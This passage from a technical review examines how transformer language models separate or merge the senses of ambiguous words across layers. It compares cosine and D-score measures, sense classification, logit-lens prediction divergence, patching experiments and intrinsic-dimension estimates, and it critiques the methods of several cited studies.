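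Scores were much lower in Chinese, where the best was 10.6 and RoBERTa and GPT-2 barely distinguished the senses. Ma and colleagues attribute this to mostly English training data and the ambiguity of individual Chinese characters. The best layers also differed between languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, scores peaked at layer 6 in English and layer 23 in Chinese. Yet Ma and colleagues describe Llama's Chinese curves as peaking in the lower to middle layers and then declining to a plateau. Both accounts can be roughly right only if the curve is nearly flat, in which case the exact position of the peak means little.

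### Related meanings in Spanish

*Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) also included related meanings. The researchers put 102 ambiguous nouns in 812 pairs of short sentences. In most pairs, the two sentences differed only in one modifier. "Aceite" (oil) has the same sense in "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de cocina" (cooking oil), and a different one in "aceite de motor" (motor oil). The researchers asked native speakers to rate from 1 to 5 how related the two uses were, and kept the ratings of 131 people. Same-sense pairs averaged 4.35 and different-sense pairs averaged 2.11.

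The main model was BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 12 layers. The cosine distance between two uses of a word predicted whether they shared a sense most accurately at layer 6, where the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs was also largest. Distance explained 35% of the variance in the human ratings at layer 7 (R² = 0.35) and 36% at layer 12, so the fit was nearly flat after layer 7. R² stays the same if all distances shrink in proportion, so this plateau is compatible with senses moving closer together in late layers while keeping their relative positions.

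BETO's distances are also a rather poor substitute for human judgements of relatedness. Whether two uses shared a sense explained 61% of the variance in those judgements, and adding BETO's distances raised this to 66%. Compared with people's judgements, the distances underestimate how related same-sense uses are and overestimate how related different-sense uses are.

Rivière and colleagues repeated the comparison with human ratings in eleven other models. In the BERT and RoBERTa families, the fit tended to rise across layers and then level off, while in the ALBERT family it rose and then fell substantially. ALBERT applies the same weights at every layer, so a late fall doesn't require specialised weights in the late layers. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory, and the contrast between families was weaker in English models. They could not test causal models, because Spanish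 modifiers follow the noun and so could not affect its vector in such models.

### Sorting occurrences by sense

Classification tests more directly whether a model still distinguishes the senses. Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025), in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, a study led from Sapienza University of Rome, used two large collections of sentences in which each ambiguous word has a sense label. One was SemCor, with senses from the WordNet database, and the other came from the Oxford Dictionary of English. At each layer of several bidirectional models, they

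1. took every sense with at least five examples and set aside 20% of the examples for testing;
2. averaged the word's vectors over the remaining examples of each sense, which gave one centroid per sense;
3. assigned each test occurrence to whichever of that word's centroids had the highest cosine similarity to it.

The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100. BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to restore masked tokens, did best at layer 10 or 11 of 12. BERT's scores fell only slightly after that. On the Oxford sentences, the uncased version scored 88.7 at layer 11 and 88.6 at layer 12.

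DeBERTa-v3 learns a different task, detecting tokens that another network has replaced. Its score on the Oxford sentences peaked at 90.5 at layer 7, then fell to 87.2 at layer 11 and 75.9 at layer 12. This may be because the last layer only has to indicate whether a token is genuine, which doesn't require keeping the senses apart. But ELECTRA learns the same task and declined much less, from 86.6 at layer 5 to 82.2 at the last layer. On SemCor, ELECTRA did not peak until layer 9, so the training task alone does not determine which layer is best.

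Three of these models also appear in the D-score study, and both studies number the layers from 1 to 12.

| Model | Highest D-score | Best classification, Oxford | Best classification, SemCor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (uncased) | layer 7 | layer 11 | layer 10 |
| RoBERTa-base | layer 11 | layer 11 | layer 10 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | layer 5 | layer 7 | layers 7 and 8 |

In BERT, the angle between senses was largest at layer 7, but classification kept improving for several more layers. This is consistent with the invented example, because a classifier can improve while the separation stays the same or shrinks, as long as uses of the same sense move close enough together. The two studies used different sentences and words, so the difference in measures may not be the only cause of the disagreement. The disagreement is also small on SemCor, where BERT's classification score rose only from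 68.0 at layer 7 to 69.2 at layer 10.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of Gemma 3 12B, a causal model, to label words in SemCor with one of the 1,000 most frequent senses. Performance dipped at intermediate depths and partly recovered in the second half of the network, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. This appears to contradict every study that found the clearest separation in the middle layers.

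But this probe chooses among the senses of all words at once, so it must identify the word as well as the sense. It could do quite well by always recognising the word and guessing its most common sense. Rizwan and colleagues also found that, across the models they tested, the token itself was hardest to read from the hidden state around the middle of the network. The dip may therefore occur because the token is harder to identify there, rather than because its senses have merged. Limiting the choice to the senses of the word in question, as Teglia and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

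### A distance that grows to the last layer

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* reports that the senses of a word keep separating through the last layer. It compares 15 pairs such as "river bank" and "savings bank". In GPT-2 Small, the Euclidean distance between the two representations was 0.11 at layer 0, rose steadily from about layer 5 and reached 0.67 at the last layer. The distance grew 4.9-fold in TinyLlama and 5.1-fold in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 1.1-fold in unambiguous controls.

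Ma and colleagues tested two of the same models. Their D-score peaked at layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and at layer 8 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the choice of model cannot explain the disagreement.

A more likely explanation is that the vectors are averages over the whole prompt. In its method section, *Trajectory Geometry* describes taking the vector at the target token when the target is a single token such as "bank". However, its general procedure averages over all tokens in the prompt, and its list of limitations describes the trajectories as such averages. The reported numbers also point to averaging. TinyLlama and Qwen use rotary position encoding, so two occurrences of "bank" start exactly 0 apart, and no finite factor could describe the growth from there. If the vectors are averages over the prompt, they should start some distance apart because "river" and "savings" already differ.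 The curve would then show two phrases moving apart rather than two senses of one word.

Even if the vectors came from "bank" alone, the curve would not measure sense separation, because each ambiguous word appears in only two sentences, one per sense, so there are no same-sense pairs for comparison. The curve corresponds to the different-sense column in the invented table, which can rise while separation falls. The unambiguous controls are different words, so they cannot replace the missing same-sense pairs.

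Using Euclidean distance may matter less than it first appears, because the study gives the GPT-2 distances in "normalized space". If this means that all vectors have length 1, as it does for another of the study's measures, the distance equals √(2 − 2 cos) and rises and falls with the angle between them. A distance of 0.67 would then correspond to a cosine distance of about 0.22. With any other scaling, longer vectors could account for part of the rise.

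The study's figures are harder to rely on because the caption of the plot that shows the effect refers to "mock data". The study also puts the start of the separation in GPT-2 at about 22% of the network's depth, but layer 5 of 12 is at about 42%. Until someone repeats the analysis with vectors from the ambiguous word and with same-sense pairs, the study is weak evidence against a late decline.

### Effects of the model and of the measure

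The choice of measure can change whether two uses of a word appear to converge in the late layers. The clearest evidence comes from Ait Hou and Hwa, who applied several measures to the same MLP activations in GPT-2. Cosine similarity between two uses of a word started high, fell to its lowest in the middle layers and partly recovered at the end, which suggests late convergence. But the average difference in activation, taken over the neurons active in both sentences, rose through all the layers, which suggests no convergence.

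Ait Hou and Hwa suggest that the late recovery in cosine similarity may partly undo the processing of word sense. But the recovery also appeared between different words with different meanings, so merging senses can't explain it there. A component that all tokens acquire in the last layers would explain both cases. The layer with the lowest similarity also varied considerably from word to word, so an average curve may describe few words well.

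Similarly, the same cosine distances between BETO's hidden states distinguished senses best at layer 6 but fitted the human ratings best, by a small margin, at layer 12. The results for GPT-2 Small probably also differ because the studies used different measures. Raw cosine distance peaks in the middle layers in Scott and colleagues' data, the D-score peaks at layer 9, and the distance in *Trajectory Geometry* peaks at the end. The three studies also used different sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

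Differences between models are easiest to establish within a single study, where the sentences and the measure stay the same. The early peak in Llama 3 and the late one in GPT-2 are therefore real differences between models, at least for English homonyms. DeBERTa-v3's sharp drop at its last layer and the contrast between ALBERT and the other Spanish models are also real. The higher D-scores of bidirectional models are less certain, because those models could use cues that came after the word.

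Whether senses merge depends on the model. In BERT they hardly do, since classification is almost as accurate at the last layer as at the best one. They come closest to merging in DeBERTa-v3, but classification at its last layer is still correct for about three-quarters of the Oxford examples. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the D-score shows that the angle between senses shrinks after an early peak, but not whether the senses become harder to tell apart. Testing this would require applying the nearest-centroid method of Teglia and colleagues to sentences where the cue comes before the word.

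## Late layers: closer vectors, different predictions

When the angle between a word's vectors in different contexts shrinks, the model's predictions can help show whether it still distinguishes the word's senses. If two vectors for "bank" move closer together but produce increasingly different next-word predictions, their convergence does not mean that the model has lost information. Scott and colleagues report closer vectors with more different predictions in all three of their models.

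### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

They measure the difference between two predictions, or prediction divergence, with KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where P and Q are the next-token probabilities in the two contexts. Suppose that only "closed" and "flooded" can follow "bank". In the cashier's sentence the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and in the fisherman's sentence 50% each. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the order matters. The value is zero only if the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

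A model normally makes a prediction only from its last hidden state. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same final step to earlier ones:

LogitLens(h(l)) = LayerNorm[h(l)] · W

where W is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm is the model's own final normalisation. The real output depends on h(l) plus the updates of all later layers, so the lens treats those updates as zero. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the lens on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, cautions that a readable value is not evidence that the model goes on to use it. The reverse can also happen. *PatchLens* notes that information that later layers rely on may not appear among the lens's top tokens at all.

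The lens works badly if earlier layers store information in a different format from the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the average probability the lens gave each token with the average in the model's output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token itself. If the lens returned "bank" for both occurrences of "bank", it would show no difference between them, even if their vectors already differed in ways that would change the output.

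Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced the tuned lens, which first converts the hidden state to the format of the last layer:

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

They left the model unchanged and trained a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This greatly reduced the bias.

Scott and colleagues used the logit lens partly because of a finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). In Claude models, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final output instead of showing the model's intermediate steps. This is a drawback for studying intermediate reasoning, but it matters less for measuring how early two vectors contain information that will lead to different predictions, so a tuned-lens curve would have been a useful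 check. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens reasonable in late layers and less reliable in earlier ones.

### Three measurements on the same words

At every layer, Scott and colleagues compared the hidden states of an ambiguous word in two sentences. They measured the cosine distance between the states, the cosine distance between the logits (token scores) that the lens produced from them, and the KL divergence between the resulting predictions. The table shows values at early, middle and late layers for words with unrelated meanings.

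| Model | Distance between hidden states | Distance between logits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small (means) | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | rises throughout | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (medians) | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.51, 0.65, 0.55 | ranks 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (medians) | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.71 (middle), 0.61 (late) | ranks 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

Results for Llama and Qwen are reported as ranks because some of their KL values in late layers were infinite. The researchers dropped those values, ranked the remaining layers for each pair and divided by the number of layers, so the layer with the highest divergence scores 1. Words whose meanings are related, such as "mouse", followed the same patterns.

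The curves show that the vectors come closer together in the late layers, where the predictions diverge most. In their patching experiment, copying a late vector from one sentence to the other also transfers the prediction. They conclude that the late vectors still encode the distinction, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. They suggest that this explains why Capone and colleagues found in 2024 that models' ratings of the similarity between two uses of a word correlated only weakly with the similarity of the corresponding internal vectors. They also warn against relying on late-layer cosine similarity in search and clustering.

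In GPT-2 and Qwen, the vectors are closer together in the early layers than in the late ones, and in Llama the two medians are equal. These results do not fully support their statement that predictions differ most where the vectors are closest together. In Qwen's last layer, the distance rises again to 0.50, which is not significantly different from the other layers.

### Whether the vectors come closer

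The distances have no baseline from random pairs of tokens. Scott and colleagues argue that compression makes the distances too small in the middle layers. They cite Razzhigaev and colleagues, whose measure gives little information about average angles, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

The compression in that study comes almost entirely from one token. In the middle layers, the vector at the start-of-text marker becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression as the share of the total squared length of a text's vectors that lies along a few directions. One enormous vector is therefore enough to make a text look highly compressed, even if all the other vectors are at right angles to one another. When they removed the MLP output that creates this vector in Llama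 3 8B, the compression disappeared. The compression is therefore not evidence that the vectors of ordinary tokens such as "bank" point in similar directions in the middle layers, or that the distances between them are too small there.

In GPT-2, the cosine distance between hidden states fell at the end, but the distance between logits kept rising. For words with related meanings, the logit distance went from 0.10 to 0.29 to 0.41. The logits come from multiplying the hidden states by a fixed matrix, which cannot add information, so the matrix must give more weight to directions in which the two vectors differ, or less to what they share. This fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the few dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer hardly affect its predictions. In Llama and Qwen, the distance between logits fell as well.

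Scott and colleagues set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at the curves. Qwen's middle group has 34 of the 64 layers, and the other two have 15 each. A group drawn around a peak will have a higher value than its neighbours even if the peak is due to chance, so the very small p-values are not informative. The tests for Llama and Qwen also treat different layers of the same sentence pair as independent observations. Qwen's fall from 0.63 to 0.42 is large enough that this hardly matters, but Llama's fall from 0.55 to 0.48 is less certain.

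The word-order control, which they ran only on Llama, raises a different problem. The table subtracts its distances, from pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", from those for ambiguous words:

| Layers | Ambiguous words | Word-order control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

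The difference is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' sense scores, which peak in the first quarter of Llama's layers. The late fall in both sets is slightly larger for the control (15%) than for the ambiguous words (12%). Nanda and colleagues also found a late increase in similarity in Pythia when they compared ordinary tokens with and without their distant context. The subtraction is rough because the control sentences share most of their words, but it suggests that whatever brings vectors together in Llama's late layers affects tokens in general.

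### How far the predictions diverge

Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix and applying a softmax, but they don't mention the final normalisation. If they left it out, the KL divergence depends on the vectors' lengths. The table shows why, using invented logits for a two-word vocabulary.

| Logits in the two contexts | Cosine distance | Probability of the first word | KL divergence |
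|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 73% and 27% | 0.46 |
| (10, 9) and (9, 10) | 0.006 | 73% and 27% | 0.46 |
| (100, 90) and (90, 100) | 0.006 | 99.995% and 0.005% | 10.0 |

Every logit is 9 higher in the second row than in the first. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the predictions stay the same, but the cosine distance falls almost to zero. In the last row, the logits are ten times larger, which leaves the cosine distance unchanged but increases the KL divergence more than twentyfold. A growing shared component and growing vector length could therefore together make the vectors closer and the predictions more different, even if the model gets no better at distinguishing the contexts.

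Several details suggest that final normalisation, which would remove the effect of length, was missing. GPT-2's late average of 16.45, if the logarithms are natural, means that the tokens the model predicts in one context are typically about 14 million times less likely in the other. That is hard to believe, because a comma or a full stop could often follow either use. In Llama, the median ranks of 0.14, 0.46 and 0.82 almost exactly match the 0.14, 0.45 and 0.82 that would result if KL divergence rose at every layer for every pair. Since hidden states usually get longer with depth, an unnormalised lens would tend to produce such a steady rise. The infinite values are also odd, because the small constant added to avoid dividing by zero should have kept every value below about 23.

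The early values could also be too low because, as Belrose and colleagues argue, the logit lens misreads early layers. That would make the rise look steeper than it is. Neither problem affects the model's real output, so the simplest check would be to report the KL divergence between the actual next-token distributions.

Some of the late divergence could come from how the sentence pairs were selected. Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose next-token predictions differed by a KL divergence of more than 0.5 for the lens experiment and 1.0 for the patching experiment. If they measured this difference at the ambiguous word, the predictions for every remaining pair had to diverge by the last layer, but not necessarily at earlier layers.

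Their stimulus lists suggest that they did so only for patching. One candidate pair for that experiment was "Please follow me to the conference room" and "Please follow my account on Twitter". A causal model makes identical predictions after "follow" in both sentences because the text up to that point is the same, and the pair failed the check for all three models. But the lens experiment kept "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" for all three, although the predictions after "pen" are also identical. Its check must therefore have used a later position, probably the end of the sentence. As a result, the lens experiment included pairs whose predictions could not diverge at the ambiguous word. Two other such pairs were "They have a cast for acting" with "They have a cast for healing", and "The crane waded through the shallow water" with "The crane lifted the steel beam".

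The main text gives "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example patching pair. The text up to "bank" is identical in both sentences, so "bank" has the same hidden state at every layer, and copying one into the other would do nothing. The supplementary list has a different pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", where "steep" and "local" can affect the vector for "bank". Only the "follow" pair on the patching lists has identical text before the target word. The problem therefore seems limited to an illustration and a few lens pairs, too few to explain the overall pattern.

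More seriously, the word-order control covers only distances between hidden states, not predictions. After "The cat", the model should expect a verb or another noun, and after "The mouse chased the cat", a full stop. These predictions would differ greatly even though "cat" means the same thing in both. In many of the ambiguous pairs, the word also changes part of speech, as "row" does in "They sat in the front row" and "She will row the boat". Grammar alone would make the predicted next words differ in such pairs. The rise in prediction divergence may therefore have little to do with distinguishing meanings.

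### What patching and ablation add

In the patching experiment, Scott and colleagues copied the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. The table shows how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the sentence that supplied the vector. The ranges cover copying in both directions for words with unrelated meanings.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
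|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

They take the late results as causal evidence that similar-looking vectors still contain different contextual information. However, the architecture nearly guarantees those results. After the last layer, only normalisation and unembedding remain, so replacing the vector there replaces the prediction at its position, and the match must be 100%. A few layers earlier, only a few updates remain that could restore the original prediction.

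This holds only if the predictions were read at the patched position, and the results indicate that they were. A change can reach later positions only through attention, so its effect there would fade as fewer layers remained. The experiment's second measure has the same limitation. It divides the prediction's distance from the original prediction by its distance from the source's prediction. The late medians in GPT-2 and Qwen reached about 1,000 or more mainly because the denominator was close to zero.

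The middle layers are more informative. After patching there, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the top tokens matched the other sentence's, even though many later layers could still have used the recipient sentence's own words to restore its prediction. The vector at the word therefore already contained most of what determined the next token. In the early layers, the match was within the 40% overlap that the selection rule allowed before any patching, which suggests that those patches had little effect. Patching doesn't rely on the lens, so it is better evidence than the KL curve that the difference relevant to prediction builds up gradually.

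Scott and colleagues also set the residual stream to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced their three quantities in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the distance between the two occurrences, but the effect dropped sharply for layers from about the midpoint of the network. In Llama, zeroing reduced the distance by only 4–14% but reduced the KL divergence by 95–100%. They conclude that the models depend on different layers to distinguish contexts, and they found no architectural explanation for Llama's pattern.

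The residual stream is a running sum, so setting it to zero removes the outputs of all earlier layers along with the token itself, and the experiment does not isolate one layer's contribution. This may be why the results differ so much from those of Lad and colleagues, who found that models still work well after a single middle layer is deleted. Vector length could also explain some of Llama's pattern. Later layers would have to rebuild the stream from nothing, leaving shorter vectors. Without final normalisation, shorter vectors would give smaller KL divergences even if the angle between them stayed the same.

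### From reading the input to predicting the output

*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) also combines distances with interventions, but it relates the distances to the model's final output and doesn't need a lens. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Their interventions used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is", with every combination of twelve starting months and twelve intervals. To change the input "March" to "April" at some layer, they

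1. averaged the hidden states at "March" over all prompts containing it, and did the same for "April";
2. subtracted the "March" average from the "April" average;
3. added the result to the hidden state at "March" and ran the remaining layers.

They also intervened on the output by changing the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They grouped these hidden states by the answer the model gave, so the difference between the averages for "June" and "May" should push the answer from May towards June. They measured success by how much the logit of the new answer rose relative to that of the old one.

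Changing the input month or the interval worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token worked in roughly the last third. The switch was sharp and happened at similar depths in tasks using days of the week or hours on a clock. Lys and colleagues saw Gemma-2-2B's hidden states shift from the input token to the next token at a similar depth, about 65% of the way through the layers.

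Changes to an input month's vector in late layers probably fail because attention has already copied the month's information to the last token, as in the race account of Lepori and colleagues. So if two "bank" vectors come closer only in the last third of the layers, this should have little effect on how the model interprets the rest of the text.

### A full stop after a thousand texts

To study distances, Haim and McNamee took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 15 tokens and another 1,000 of 500–600 tokens. They also made versions with the words shuffled. The last token was always a full stop, so any difference between its vectors came from the preceding text. For comparison, they used the fourth token from the end, which varied between passages.

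They first measured how many directions the vectors varied in, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Three equal values give a PR of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. For the full stops, the PR rose and then fell in the early layers, and was fairly stable after that. For the varying tokens, it had a broader profile, often with several peaks. Ordinary text tended to give higher values than shuffled text. Untrained models produced different curves, so the pattern comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

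How this rise and fall relates to distance depends on how they calculated the PR. They scaled every vector to length 1 and do not mention subtracting the mean. If they didn't subtract it, the PR equals one divided by the average squared cosine over all pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. The rise and fall would then mean that the full stops pointed in less similar directions and then in more similar ones. This would have happened in the early layers rather than the late ones. If they did subtract the mean, the PR shows only how evenly the variation is spread over directions, and the average distance could be anything. Their main curves also subtract the PR of the shuffled texts, so the curves show the effect of coherent word order rather than the full stops' total variation.

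Next, they compared every pair of full stops. They ranked the pairs by how much the model's final predictions differed, using a symmetric version of KL divergence. At each layer, they also ranked the pairs by the distance between their hidden states and checked how well the two rankings matched. The match improved gradually with depth, for both angular and Euclidean distance. In late layers, full stops with closer hidden states tended to lead to more similar predictions.

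For the varying tokens, by contrast, angular distances in ordinary text were unrelated to prediction differences in the early layers but tracked them in the last third. Euclidean distances did not consistently track prediction differences. Haim and McNamee infer that a vector's direction determines the prediction in late layers, while its length reflects other properties of the token and its context.

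### Direction, length and the final normalisation

They tested this in the calendar task by changing the direction and length of the last token's vector separately. Replacing its direction with the average direction for another answer still shifted the model's answer in the late layers. Replacing its length with the average length for another answer had no clear effect at any layer.

They suggest an explanation based on the formula softmax(W h(L)). The hidden state's direction would set the relative scores of the tokens, and its length would multiply all the scores, making the prediction more or less confident. But the formula leaves out the final normalisation. Models in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families divide the last hidden state by its root mean square before unembedding, so doubling its length leaves the prediction unchanged. Length therefore has no effect at the last layer, even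 on the model's confidence, because of the architecture.

A vector's length can still matter in earlier layers. Each part of a layer works from a normalised copy of the stream, so the size of its update doesn't depend on the length of the stream's vector. An update of the same size turns a long vector less than a short one, so a large increase in length could stop later layers from changing the prediction. The intervention probably did not test this, because the last tokens' vectors may all have had nearly the same length in such similar prompts.

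Giving an input month the average direction of another month had little effect, even in the early layers, where adding the difference between the averages worked well. This result is harder to explain, because a vector with the average direction of "April" and a normal length should be close to the real vector for "April". Haim and McNamee take the result to mean that direction alone does not control early processing, but this would be more convincing if they explained why the two interventions differ so much.

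### Closer on average, but better ordered

Scott and colleagues conclude that late-layer distance is a poor indicator of how much predictions differ, while Haim and McNamee find that it becomes a better one. Both can be true, because Scott and colleagues compare averages between layers, and Haim and McNamee compare pairs within a layer. The invented example below has four pairs of occurrences of a token.

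| Pair | Difference between final predictions | Distance in a middle layer | Distance in a late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| C | 3 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| D | 4 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Every pair moves closer together, and the averages match Qwen's medians. The rank correlation between the distances and the differences between predictions is 0 in the middle layer and 1 in the late layer, where pairs that are farther apart always have predictions that differ more.

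Real models could produce this pattern if late layers shrink differences that don't matter for the next token more than those that do. In the example, pair A's contexts may differ in many ways that hardly affect the next word, so its distance halves. Pair D's contexts lead to different next words, and it keeps most of its separation. Gurnee and colleagues saw a related change in the last few layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the predicted next token replaced the concepts readable from a hidden state.

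If so, whether to distrust late-layer similarity depends on what the similarity is used for. Late-layer distances could work better for finding contexts that lead to similar continuations, but worse for finding uses with the same meaning, because a riverside "bank" and a financial one can both come before a full stop.

No one has yet shown both effects in the same data. The full stops have no separate senses, and Haim and McNamee do not report whether their average distance falls in late layers. Scott and colleagues have over 150 pairs of ambiguous words per model but did not check whether pairs that were further apart within a given layer also had more different final predictions. Their pairs involve many different words, and differences between words could hide the effect of context, so this test would work best with several pairs for each word.

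## Whether the layers spread contexts out or pull them together

The vectors for ten thousand occurrences of "bank" form a cloud at each layer. Pairwise distances show whether the cloud widens or narrows from layer to layer, but not how many directions it varies in, so researchers have measured that too. They have also asked whether the layers shrink or enlarge differences between vectors, which would help explain why a token's representations in two contexts converge or diverge.

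### Counting directions from distances

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but an ant walking on it has only two directions to choose from. To estimate this number, researchers compare distances to near neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows in proportion to r to the power d, so doubling the number of neighbours takes a radius 2^(1/d) times as large. This gives

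d ≈ ln 2 / ln(r₂ₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour. If the 20th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 1.07 times as far, the dimension is about 10. The estimator in the studies below, GRIDE, fits the distribution of these ratios over all the points. Because it uses only ratios, the estimate stays the same if every distance halves. A rise in dimension is therefore not the same as divergence, and a fall is not the same as convergence.

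Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied this to five causal models with 32 layers each. They took the last hidden state of 20-word passages, 10,000 at a time. Although the vectors had 4,096 numbers, their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four of the models it peaked somewhere between layers 6 and 20, and in OPT between layers 17 and 23. The peak shrank greatly when they shuffled the words, and it developed during training. They conclude that these layers are where the models first build an abstract representation of the text. (Haim and McNamee's full stops, measured in another way, reached their peak earlier.)

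These passages ended in all sorts of words, so the cloud mixed differences between words with differences between contexts.

### From one noun to ten thousand

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, separated the two. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun in the fourth sentence and took the hidden state at that noun. Each of their eleven data sets had 10,000 passages, but the number of distinct nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000.

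What the estimate measures depends on how many neighbours it uses. In the set with 100 nouns, each noun occurs 100 times, so each vector has 99 others from the same noun. If occurrences of a noun are closer to each other than to those of other nouns, an estimate that uses up to 99 neighbours covers only occurrences of the same noun, and one that uses more also includes other nouns.

| Neighbours compared | Which nouns they come from | What the estimate reflects |
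|---|---|---|
| 8th and 16th | Both from the same noun | How one noun varies with context |
| 64th and 128th | The nearer from the same noun, the farther from another | A mixture |
| 128th and 256th | Both from other nouns | How nouns differ from each other |

With N passages and n nouns, the change begins when the farther neighbour's rank k reaches N/n. For k = 128, this happens at n = N/k, or about 78 nouns. The estimates changed at the predicted point in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested.

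They also checked the assumption behind it. For each vector, they took as many nearest neighbours as there were other occurrences of its noun and measured what share came from that noun. The share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers, then fell, most of all in the sets with many nouns, where it ended at about 0.2 to 0.4. This is still far above chance. With 5,000 nouns, each vector has only one other occurrence of its noun among 9,999 candidates, so a share of 0.2 is about 2,000 times what random neighbours would give. The test is also harder than with 25 nouns, because many more similar words could be among the nearest neighbours.

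A share of 1 means that all other occurrences of a noun are closer to a given occurrence than any occurrence of a different noun is. So a typical noun's representations can vary a good deal across contexts in the middle layers without overlapping with another noun's. The average could hide exceptions, such as a homonym whose two senses lie far apart. The late decline shows that representations of different nouns begin to overlap, but not whether each noun's representations spread out or the nouns all move closer together. Either would fit a causal model whose representations are shifting from encoding the current word to predicting the next one.

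Cheng and colleagues found that vectors that were nearest neighbours at the peak tended to be far apart in the first layer, and inferred that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. These results call that inference into question. If a noun's nearest neighbours in the middle layers are other occurrences of the same noun, those layers still contain that information. Both findings can hold, because in ordinary text many of the final words occur only once in a sample, so their nearest neighbour has to be a different word.

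The dimension still peaked in the middle layers when all the neighbours came from the same noun, so the contexts of a single noun seem to vary in more directions there than in earlier or later layers. This resembles the rise and fall of distance in Scott and colleagues' data, but the dimension could peak without any change in the average distance.

### What this means for earlier dimension results

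Comparisons of dimension between groups of words are now harder to trust. In a first test with k = 128, Osman and colleagues found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions. That sample had over 2,600 nouns, with about four occurrences each, and about 43 prepositions, with over 200 occurrences each. The test therefore mostly compared differences between nouns with variation within single prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding that function words are among the words whose vectors vary most with context.

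The middle peak looks real, since it appears whether the neighbours come from one noun or many. A second peak near the last layer is more doubtful. Osman and colleagues saw a sharp one only when the neighbours came from many nouns, and they call it an artefact. The estimate probably jumps there because the clouds of different nouns overlap in late layers. Before that, when the nearer neighbour lies inside a noun's cloud and the farther one outside it, the gap between clouds makes the ratio of distances large and the estimate low. Cheng and colleagues also found a late peak in all five of their models, smaller than the main one in four, and it might have the same cause. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* argues more broadly that common estimators do not track the true dimension at all.

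### A few enormous numbers

Massive activations, values in the residual stream that can be a thousand or more times the typical size, can also look like a loss of directions. They appear on a few tokens, mostly the start-of-text marker and some delimiters. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep their direction.

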